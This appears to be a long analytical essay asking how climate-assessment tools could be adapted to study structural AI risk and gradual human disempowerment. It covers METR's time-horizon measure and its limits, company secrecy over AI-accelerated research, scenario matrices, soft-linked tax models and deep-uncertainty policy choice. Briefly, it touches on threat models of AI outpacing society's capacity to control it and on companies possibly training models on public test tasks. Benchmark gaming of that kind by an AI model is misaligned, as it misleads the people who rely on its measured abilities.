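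The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any "IPCC for AI". It regards the IPCC as mixing science with politics, and fears that a copy would make a contested view of AI's dangers official and encourage heavy regulation. The objection about politics applies less to the existing AI bodies, because governments do not negotiate their texts. The worry about an official view is stronger. Bengio has warned publicly about AI for years and leads both assessments, so someone who distrusts his judgement has few alternatives of similar standing. The best answer would be to publish dissent clearly. The UN panel states that members need not endorse every point, but that statement does not identify who disagreed about what.

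AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* raises practical doubts about the UN panel. Members are unpaid, reports cost money, and experts in poorer countries may already lack resources. This concern is reasonable, and Kenya has made a similar complaint about the IPCC. AEI also asks whether the panel's aim is the best research on safe and trustworthy AI or a wider sharing of AI's benefits. A study of structural risk cannot separate these aims, because who gains income and influence from AI is part of the risk.

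### A panel built on social science

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) has a much stronger base in the social sciences. Researchers founded it in Switzerland in 2023 as an independent organisation inspired by the IPCC, but governments have no control over it. Its members include communication scholars, political scientists and psychologists as well as computer scientists. They study threats to the supply of reliable information, such as disinformation and the misuse of AI.

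The IPCC neglected most social research partly because few fields had combined their results systematically, a problem that IPIE's methods address. For one of IPIE's first reports, its researchers examined several hundred peer-reviewed studies of ways to counter online misinformation and pooled comparable results statistically. They found the best support for labelling content and giving people corrections, a finding that a minister can use almost as easily as an estimate of warming.

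The method needs many studies that measure similar things, but few such studies exist on the larger political questions. In 2025 IPIE reported that people had used generative AI in about 80% of the previous year's competitive national elections, mostly to create content. That figure indicates how widespread the practice was, but it doesn't measure whether the content changed any votes.

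## Where does the comparison between climate change and structural AI risk fail?

Climate researchers had some natural advantages, most of which researchers who study structural AI risk lack. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, anyone with the right instrument can measure how much is in the air, and the atmosphere does not respond to forecasts. How much a missing advantage matters depends on the tool, because a numerical model may need one that an assessment can do without.

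### A common measure of AI progress

Radiative forcing let economists and climate modellers exchange results using a single number. The equivalent for AI would be a quantity that technical researchers can measure and that economists and political scientists can use without knowing how the systems were built. The main candidates are computing power, indices of test scores and the "time horizon".

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and operations add up much as tonnes of emissions do. But what a given amount of computing power can achieve keeps changing. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that the year's advances came largely without bigger training runs. GATE accounts for better software by counting effective FLOP, but researchers estimate that adjustment from the same capabilities that computing power is supposed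 to predict.

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, so it more directly reflects what AI models can do. But a point on such an index does not correspond to any amount of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculates its own version. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, warns that Anthropic's version covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

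METR's own measure, the time horizon, expresses capability in hours of human work, a unit that economists already use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to finish tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

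chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1 and the horizon were 12 hours, the model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

The horizon for o3, a leading model in 2025, was about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and locating the point where the curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes. METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer.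 By September, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The models were still improving, but METR had too few long tasks to measure by how much.

METR can fix this by adding harder tasks, as it did in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and models did worse where they needed judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

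Testing AI on longer tasks also cannot produce a single horizon, because the horizon varies by type of task. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. OpenAI found that the price of a software job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. A labour economist who knows only that the horizon is 12 hours therefore cannot tell which jobs are at risk.

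Some critics reject the measure altogether. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the values for 2025 depended on 14 tasks whose topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that six years of data and similar trends elsewhere still support exponential growth. But a model of the labour market needs accurate task lengths as well as a growth rate, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests.

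The best reply to all this is that researchers can agree on an assumption without being able to measure it. The forcing levels in climate scenarios are assumptions about 2100, and AI researchers could likewise describe a future by listing what AI will be able to do and at what cost. Such a list is enough for a scenario, but equations need quantities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, defines a gap between the capability of AI and society's capacity to control it, then concedes that neither has an agreed measure. Researchers can't calculate that gap without measuring both in the same units.

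### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Sociologists have long studied predictions that come true because people believe them. If enough customers think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The best-known case in computing is Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers planned their products around it, which helped keep it true for decades.

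METR's chart may be having a similar effect. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the best time horizon and investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is slowing. It also attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on chips and data centres partly to hopes that the curve will continue. Nobody has measured how much the chart adds to that spending.

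Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If voters believe that AI will soon replace them, they may elect a government that stops it. A forecaster who knew how people react could allow for this. Suppose that 20% of firms would automate their offices whatever anyone predicted, and that every ten points in a published forecast would lead another 5% of firms to do so. A forecast of 20% would prove too low, because 30% of firms would then automate, but a forecast of 40% would be correct. However, nobody knows how firms and voters would react to a credible forecast of mass automation, or even whether they would speed automation up or slow it down.

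Defenders of the comparison can answer that the social part of climate models never had laws of this kind either. Emissions depend on what governments decide, so modellers published several scenarios instead of one forecast.

The reply is correct about the social half. But when governments respond to a forecast of warming by changing emissions, a given concentration of greenhouse gases still causes the same amount of warming. The technical half of AI research has no such constant relationship, because it studies products that people are still designing. If companies respond to METR's chart by training models on the kinds of task it contains, a 12-hour horizon no longer means what it did.

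### Assessment cycles and model releases

An AI panel that worked at the IPCC's speed would describe systems that people no longer used. The IPCC's seventh assessment began in 2023, when the leading AI model, GPT-4, could complete tasks that take a programmer about four minutes. Less than three years later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks 180 times as long, and governments had still not agreed when the IPCC would publish its assessment. AI can change a lot even between yearly reports. When Bengio and colleagues published the first full edition of their report in January 2025, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and their importance was uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day.

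Faster publication only helps if there are new results to publish, and studies of people take time. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Within a year, that result was out of date and the method had become unreliable. When METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, it estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most may have dropped out of the experiment.

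However, some of the evidence ages more slowly. Research on rentier states, how parliaments raise taxes, or how armies refuse orders does not go out of date when a company releases a new model. Structural risk depends heavily on institutions like these, which change slowly, so an assessment could update its chapters on capabilities every few months and its chapters on politics every few years. Findings that connect the two, such as the effect of a particular kind of AI on a particular kind of job, are the most likely to go out of date.

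### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can check a government's emissions figures against the concentration of gases in the air. AI researchers outside the leading companies often have no comparable way to check those companies' figures, such as Anthropic's on how much AI speeds up its own research.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming among other things that the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed, and only Claude had checked the calculation.

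From mid-August to late October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The table lists this estimate with the other figures.

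| Reported increase | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much more productive staff felt with the newest internal model | Informal polls of employees |
| 8 times | Code merged per day | Anthropic |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's output | Kwa, from the code figure |
| 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | Growth in test scores, including unreleased models | METR, using Anthropic's index |
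| 1.7 times | The same acceleration, without the newest unreleased models | Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 |

METR called the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The last two rows matter more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

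Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Whether Anthropic has reached that point depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's best guess is about 80%, but outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

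Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about speeding up competitors is serious, since publishing the details could increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had a financial interest in what investors read.

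In May, the independent reviewer METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's later finding that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration overall. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on AI companies for access, and they give it free use of their models.

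Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a draft state report that cites attempts by the tobacco and energy industries to undermine evidence of their products' risks. The draft argues that independent assessment could have given governments better evidence. The comparison with AI companies holds for motives, but university scientists could study the atmosphere without access to oil companies' records. Nobody outside Anthropic can test a model that Anthropic has not released unless the company agrees or a law requires it.

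Researchers depend less on AI companies for information about the later steps towards structural harm. Tax offices know where a state's revenue comes from, and political scientists can observe whether a parliament still overrules its officials. Company secrecy therefore most harms forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how soon.

### What counts as disempowerment

Scientists can add up carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes and agree on how to measure warming, but researchers have no agreed way to measure disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that even within the armed forces, the idea still needs a formal framework to define it. The paper also warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

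Existing definitions of disempowerment measure different things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines it partly by how inaccurate a person's beliefs about reality are. The study covers only individuals, because researchers can observe them. In users' feedback, it found that the potential for disempowerment had grown over time, but it could not establish why.

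*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* instead proposes an index:

disempowerment = V(alone) − expected V(with the adviser)

V(alone) is how well a person could have done without the AI adviser, and the second term is how well they can expect to do when they respond to its advice. Both terms use the goals the person had at the start. The paper leaves for later work cases in which the adviser changes those goals.

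*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People who hand decisions to AI have not lost their power if they can still take the decisions back.

A patient might follow correct medical advice from an AI system without consulting a doctor. Her beliefs are accurate and she gets more of what she wants, so she need not count as disempowered on either of the first two measures. She can also go back to her doctor. But if most patients do the same, the health system will need fewer people, the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Adding up individual results would not reveal this change. Influence, unlike carbon, is also relative, because one group's greater say over a budget leaves less for everyone else.

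Defenders of the comparison can point out that climate researchers agree about temperature but have argued for decades about harm, including what value to put on a life and which discount rate to use. The proper counterpart to temperature would be an intermediate quantity, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages. Statisticians already measure both. Neither measures disempowerment directly, just as temperature doesn't directly measure deaths from warming.

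This reply removes much, but not all, of the difference. Nearly all climate researchers agree that 4 °C of warming would be worse than 2 °C, and they argue about how much worse. With AI, people also disagree about whether some outcomes are bad at all. Kulveit and colleagues regard a rich society that no longer directs its own economy as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's living standards fall. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, the same society would be a complete success, and more data on wages cannot settle that disagreement.

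### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, questions whether societies would reach such an outcome. In it, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh remain close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He grants that these accounts cover politics and culture as well as machines, but objects that their feedback loops all make matters worse, as if nobody would push back.

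Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe AI is doing. Workers may blame it for lay-offs that a manager's mistake caused.
- **Mobilisation.** English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily.
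- **Institutions.** The European Union's labour protections and China's control over companies could lead to very different results from the American market.
- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people will bond with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it.

He expects these forces to produce branching paths, possibly with open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. His term "social singularity" means a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological breakthrough. This break could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it.

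Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that firms' growing political influence would weaken the institutions through which people would resist. They also include one mechanism in which expectations matter. If a student expects AI to translate better than people, she will not train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives clients another reason to use AI. This mechanism partly answers the charge that they neglect beliefs, though it is another feedback loop that makes the problem worse.

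Past protesters had leverage because someone needed their work, and this is the best answer to the historical examples. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace, and the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about what happens when workers become replaceable. Even with that leverage, the Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. The answer is weaker for the early stages of disempowerment, when firms and governments would still need people. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people organise before they lose their leverage. Researchers could study this by comparing industries and countries where automation arrived at different speeds.

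Defenders could also treat gradual disempowerment as a baseline, like a climate scenario without climate policy. Protest does not refute a baseline, because the scenario is meant to show what happens if nobody acts effectively. But readers easily mistake a baseline for a forecast, as they have with climate scenarios, and Kulveit and colleagues encourage this mistake by describing the outcome as a natural evolution of current trends.

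Jedlička's alternative is no more precise. He admits that he offers no systematic way to build scenarios and does not specify when each mechanism would prevail. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, which makes his view hard to test against those scenarios.

### Which differences matter for which tool?

Structural AI risk differs from climate change in two ways that, for now, rule out a single numerical model. Researchers have no common measure of AI capability, where the causal chain starts, and no agreed measure of lost influence, where it ends. Until they can define these quantities, they cannot estimate an equation relating them, however much computing power they have. Smaller models of particular links, such as the effect of automation on tax revenue, do not have this problem. The way AI companies respond to tests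 makes the large model even harder to build, because a relationship estimated from current test scores may not hold for future ones.

The rapid pace of AI development and companies' control of evidence mainly slow an assessment. A panel can revise some chapters more often and tell readers which evidence it was not allowed to see. Secrecy is the more dangerous problem because, if no independent reviewer sees the internal data, the panel may confidently report the wrong trend and no later chapter will correct it.

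Climate research also had the remaining problems in its early decades. Its damage estimates were weak, its researchers disagreed about values, and nobody could predict how societies would respond to warnings. Most of these problems persist, but climate researchers have worked around them by publishing results for a range of assumptions.

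## Which parts of the climate structure could be used for AI, and in what form?

People in other fields have wanted to copy the IPCC for years. In 2014, for example, Woolhouse and Farrar called for a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive drugs. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, considered that proposal and concluded that the IPCC model does not transfer easily. They found that the designers of any global assessment face three trade-offs, none of which has a perfect solution:

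- Global or local: research on whole systems speaks to a world audience, but causes and effects differ from place to place.
- Detached or policy-relevant: scientists who avoid questions of value protect their authority, but may tell governments little that helps them decide.
- Consensus or conflict: a single agreed position has weight, but it can leave out uncertain findings and real disagreements.

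The best position on each trade-off differs between parts of structural AI risk. An AI model can do roughly the same things in Oslo as in Lagos, so one global review of capabilities makes sense. But tax law, unions and courts differ so much between countries that a global average of their strength would mean little.

Pearce and Mahony also describe an earlier choice, in the 1980s, between studying how particular societies cope with their climate and detecting and managing a global trend. The scientists who favored the global approach prevailed, partly because models of the whole atmosphere had become dominant. Critics say that adaptation then came last, treated as a consequence of failing to cut emissions. AI research could easily repeat this pattern. METR's chart of time horizons shows a global trend that anyone can follow, but no equally well-known chart tracks who makes the decisions inside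 ministries.

### The AI scenarios that already exist

Shared scenarios are the easiest component to copy, and several organisations have started. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four paths for AI capability. The table's last column gives the length of software task that AI would complete in half of its attempts in mid-2030.

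| Path | What AI can do in 2030 | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks, with a lot of human help | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Many digital tasks that take professionals about a month | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks, at or above human level | Over a month |

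The figures in the last column extend METR's time horizon from 137 minutes in 2025. In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each comes 10% faster than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up per doubling, and in 2034 with a 3% speed-up. Like the climate modellers, they do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, although the experts they consulted mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues.

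The lowest path, Progress Stalls, was already out of date for software when the paper appeared in February 2026. That month METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, three times the path's limit for 2030. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than this path assumes.

Hobbs and colleagues discuss regulation, public opinion and the ownership of AI only as influences on the speed of progress, so their paths provide just one of the two axes a scenario matrix needs.

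The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios that combine AI capability with access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. In two of them, AI has about the same abilities but society differs. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. Comparing the two shows that AI's abilities alone do not determine the outcome, but it cannot identify which other factors do, because the scenarios differ in adoption, access to AI and international cooperation all at once.

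The Government Office for Science left British government action out of its five scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against each one. This is sensible for that purpose, but it means that the scenarios don't describe how the British state might change, so none of them can show it becoming less responsive to its citizens.

Two other sets of scenarios come close to covering structural risk. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It names the climate storylines as a model for this work. However, it left job losses out of the nine questions because it thought they would largely follow from how autonomous AI becomes. Research on structural risk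 has to allow for the possibility that the same AI could lead to very different wages in different countries. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does vary AI progress and workforce trends separately, but mainly to help companies plan their strategies and investments.

### A scenario matrix for structural AI risk

The table sketches a possible fuller matrix, with three of the OECD's capability paths as rows and institutional storylines as columns. The cells contain guesses for researchers to test.

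| | Adjustment: governments reform taxes and keep people in charge of decisions | Drift: firms and ministries automate wherever it saves money | Backlash: workers and voters try to stop automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Slows | Wages hold up and reform is cheap | Wages slowly lose ground | Strikes work because employers still need the strikers |
| Progress Continues | People keep the final say, at a growing cost | The state comes to depend on taxes from AI | Some countries ban uses of AI that others allow |
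| Progress Accelerates | Reform has to come before most people see the need for it | Gradual disempowerment in its full form | Perhaps an empty cell, if protesters have lost their leverage |

Comparing cells within a row would show how much institutions matter when the technology is the same, and comparing them within a column would show how much faster progress matters under the same institutions. The table would cover what both critics and proponents of gradual disempowerment expect.

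To use the matrix, researchers would have to agree on a short list of assumptions for each row and column. Each row would specify the kinds of task AI can do, their cost, and the year AI reaches that level. Each column would specify tax rates, the ownership of AI companies, and which decisions a person must make. Keeping the year separate from the ability would keep the scenarios useful for longer. A study of what happens when AI can do half of all office work is still useful if that level arrives in 2028 instead of 2032, just as a study of 4 °C of warming is still useful if the date changes. The speed of the change also matters, since a country can retrain more people in ten years than in two, so some studies would need a fast and a slow version of the same row.

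One shortcut would be to adapt the climate storylines, which already have figures for population and income. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, argue that those storylines need to account better for AI in any case. But the storylines run to 2100, a timescale too coarse for a technology that changes every few months, and they were not designed to track who funds the state.

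### Checking that a storyline is consistent

CFG's researchers judged by hand which combinations made sense, and it is easy to make mistakes this way. In describing their method, they first define a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but later define it as at least a year when they use it to rule out a combination.

Cross-impact analysis provides an explicit check of whether a storyline is consistent. Experts choose the storyline's main factors, give each factor a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. In the test described in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), analysts add up the scores that each possible state receives from the other factors' states in the storyline. The storyline is consistent if every factor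 is in its highest-scoring state.

The scores below are invented to show the method. Each score measures how strongly the state on the left promotes the state at the top. The opposite of the state at the top gets the same score with its sign reversed.

| | Fast automation | Strong unions | Protective laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automation | | −2 | +1 |
| Slow automation | | +1 | 0 |
| Strong unions | −1 | | +2 |
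| Weak unions | +1 | | −2 |
| Protective laws | −2 | +1 | |
| No protective laws | +1 | −1 | |

A storyline with fast automation, strong unions and no protective laws fails. Strong unions receive −2 from fast automation and −1 from the lack of laws, a total of −3, so the unions would weaken. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass: fast automation with weak unions and no protective laws, and slow automation with strong unions and protective laws.

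These two futures roughly match the positions of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose leverage, and Jedlička, who expects resistance. The same judgements about cause and effect can therefore support either future, depending on where a country starts. That would make the present strength of unions and labour law worth measuring, whichever side is right about the long run.

Real exercises are much larger. Ross and Ross used 15 factors with three states each for Germany's energy transition, which requires 1,890 scores and allows about 14 million combinations. They reduced the effort by using one AI model to simulate a debate among five experts, with more than 250,000 words of recorded reasoning. The result has not been peer reviewed. A single model simulating five people is also a doubtful source of independent opinions, particularly about the political effects of AI.

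The scores are opinions, whoever gives them, and a consistent storyline can still be very unlikely. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method identifies stable states and does not represent sudden breaks, such as a coup or a general strike. The method is best suited to choosing the cells of a scenario matrix and showing exactly where experts disagree.

### Soft linking: from wages to the tax base

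Soft linking means running separate models and passing agreed outputs between them. For the tax and representation chain, AI evaluators would estimate which tasks AI can do, labour economists would work out how that affects wages, and public finance specialists would calculate the effect on revenue.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 60% of national income goes to labour and 40% to the owners of capital, and that the state taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. Its revenue, as a share of national income, is

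(0.60 × 30%) + (0.40 × 15%) = 18% + 6% = 24%

Labour pays 18 of the 24 points, or 75% of revenue. Now suppose that the labour economists' model shows labour's share of income falling to 30%:

(0.30 × 30%) + (0.70 × 15%) = 9% + 10.5% = 19.5%

Revenue falls by nearly a fifth as a share of income, and labour's share of that revenue falls from 75% to about 46%. If national income grew by 23% at the same time, the state would collect as much money as before. Labour's share of revenue would still be about 46%, because it depends only on how income is divided and on the tax rates.

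Results also have to pass back up the chain. A government short of money may raise taxes on wages, which makes workers more expensive and gives firms another reason to automate. The finance team would therefore send its new tax rates back to the labour economists, and the teams would repeat the exchange until the numbers stopped changing. Real tax systems also tax spending, so the teams would need to agree on definitions before they started.

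With soft linking, unlike with a single merged model, each team can replace its own model without rebuilding everyone else's. If one link proves wrong, the other teams can also see which results used it. This is why the central banks that had adopted the retracted damage estimates could tell their members that most of their energy results were unaffected. Soft linking is slower, though, because people have to carry out and check each exchange.

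The next link in the chain, from the tax base to a government's responsiveness to its citizens, has no agreed equation.

### What oil states can tell us

The best evidence on that link comes from oil-exporting countries. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He attributed this to low taxes, strong security forces, and a lack of the industrial and office jobs that help people organise.

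Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of oil from everything else that makes Saudi Arabia different from Denmark. They followed individual countries over time, with records going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that this analysis combined two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Andersen and Ross argued that oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies after governments took control of it.

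Experiments on individuals also give conflicting results. In Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people prompted to think about their taxes were more willing to monitor and challenge their local government than people prompted to think about a windfall. In Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

Even a settled answer about oil would only partly apply to AI. Most of the research is about whether dictatorships survive, while the worry about AI extends to democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But AI might replace police officers and civil servants, which oil does not, so citizens could lose more leverage. Private companies also own the leading AI systems, whereas many governments own their oil. If a state depends on whoever funds it, it might become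 more responsive to those companies rather than to nobody.

A soft-linked study can give the 46% figure to political scientists and ask them for several possible consequences, with the evidence for each. Reducing this literature to one coefficient in a model would be misleading.

### Comparing models

Climate scientists have run organised comparisons of their models since the 1990s. The organisers give every team the same inputs and ask for the same outputs in a common format. If the results still differ, the cause must lie in the models, not the inputs. Energy modellers have done this for longer, through a forum at Stanford University founded in 1976.

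AI economists badly need such an exercise because their published forecasts start from different assumptions about AI. Organisers could ask each team to assume that AI will be able to do 40% of all tasks in 2030, and to report output, wages and tax revenue for the following decade. GATE does not calculate wages, so its entry for them would be blank, which would itself be useful information.

The results would need careful reading, because models that share an assumption will agree even if it is wrong. Climate scientists can also test their models against the past. In the latest round, several models simulated faster warming than the historical evidence supported, and in 2021 the IPCC used that evidence to narrow its projections instead of simply averaging the models. The closest test for AI would be to check whether the economic models can reproduce the effects of computers on wages and jobs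 after 1980. A model that failed would deserve less trust, but one that passed might still be wrong about a technology that can do nearly all cognitive work.

An exercise of this kind needs a coordinator, a common data format, and several teams willing to risk being publicly wrong. For the political link, where there are hardly any models to compare, organisers could give a group of political scientists the same description of a country, ask them the same questions separately, and report the spread of their answers.

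### Choosing a policy without knowing the last link

DICE and GATE are used to find the best policy under a single set of assumptions, while decision-making under deep uncertainty is used to find policies that do tolerably well across many futures. The IPCC defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system are related, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. Structural AI risk meets all three conditions.

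The tax example shows how the method works. Labour's share of income has fallen to 30%, and the government has four options.

| Policy | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Revenue, as a share of income | Wages' part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current rates | 30% | 15% | 19.5% | 46% |
| Tax capital more | 30% | 21.4% | 24% | 37.5% |
| Tax wages more | 45% | 15% | 24% | 56% |
| Tax both more | 38% | 18% | 24% | 47.5% |

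Suppose political scientists offer three possible rules, again invented. Under the first, where a government gets its revenue has no effect on how responsive it is. Under the second, responsiveness falls in proportion as the share of revenue from wages falls. Under the third, responsiveness stays the same until that share drops below 40%, then collapses.

Under the first rule, the best choice is to tax capital more, since that fills the revenue gap without charging workers more. If the third rule is true, this is the worst of the four choices. Taxing wages more keeps the state most dependent on workers, but a 45% tax would push firms to replace them. Taxing both is not the best choice under either of the first two rules, but it restores the full revenue, stays above the 40% threshold and raises the cost of labour by much less than the 45% tax would. A cautious government might therefore choose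 it without finding out which rule is right.

The government could also plan to change course. If it taxed both, for instance, it could agree now to reopen the question once wages' share of revenue fell from 47.5% to 45%, which is still above the 40% threshold. Flood planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand already work this way. They identify the sea level or flood frequency at which a defence would stop working, and prepare the next step before conditions reach that point.

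*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how these ideas entered climate assessments. It reports that Working Group III wrote in 2001 that the relevant question was the best course for the near term, not for the next hundred years. The clearest application came two decades later, in the 2021 report's sea level projections. Alongside the likely range, the report gave low-confidence projections that included the uncertain ice-sheet melting left out of the 2007 report, so planners could test coastal defences against both.

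Most of the paper's writers had worked on IPCC reports, and some work at RAND, a research organisation that helped to develop these methods, so they are sympathetic to both the IPCC and the approach. They still report that the IPCC used the approach only in part. In the last round, for example, Working Group III assessed more than 1,200 scenarios but used judgement to choose a handful to illustrate the results. It did not use the statistical tools that would have searched the full set for the conditions under which a policy fails.

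The method has a more serious limit for AI. A flood planner knows what happens when water rises above a wall and is mainly unsure when it will. With AI and representation, the mechanism itself is uncertain, so a policy that works under three rules may fail under a fourth that nobody wrote down. People also have to decide what counts as tolerable. The method makes this choice visible but can't settle it, and a finance minister and a trade unionist would probably draw the line in different places.

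### Working groups that plan their exchanges

An assessment of structural AI risk could use three working groups, one each for capabilities, for work and the economy, and for institutions. The IPCC's experience suggests that when one group passes findings to another, it should start from what the receiving group needs. The IPCC's 2021 sea-level projections are a good example. Climate scientists usually estimate how high the sea will be in a given year. For Working Group II, they also estimated the range of years in which the sea would reach a given height, because an engineer with a one-metre wall needs to know how long it will be high enough.

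The equivalent for AI would begin with the institutions group, which might ask when AI will be able to decide a claim for disability benefit without a human official, at what cost and with how many errors. The capabilities group would answer with a range of years, which is more useful to a scholar of public administration than a time horizon of 12 hours. The institutions group would then report back, for example on which countries' courts would require a human decision anyway, and the economists would adjust their estimates of adoption.

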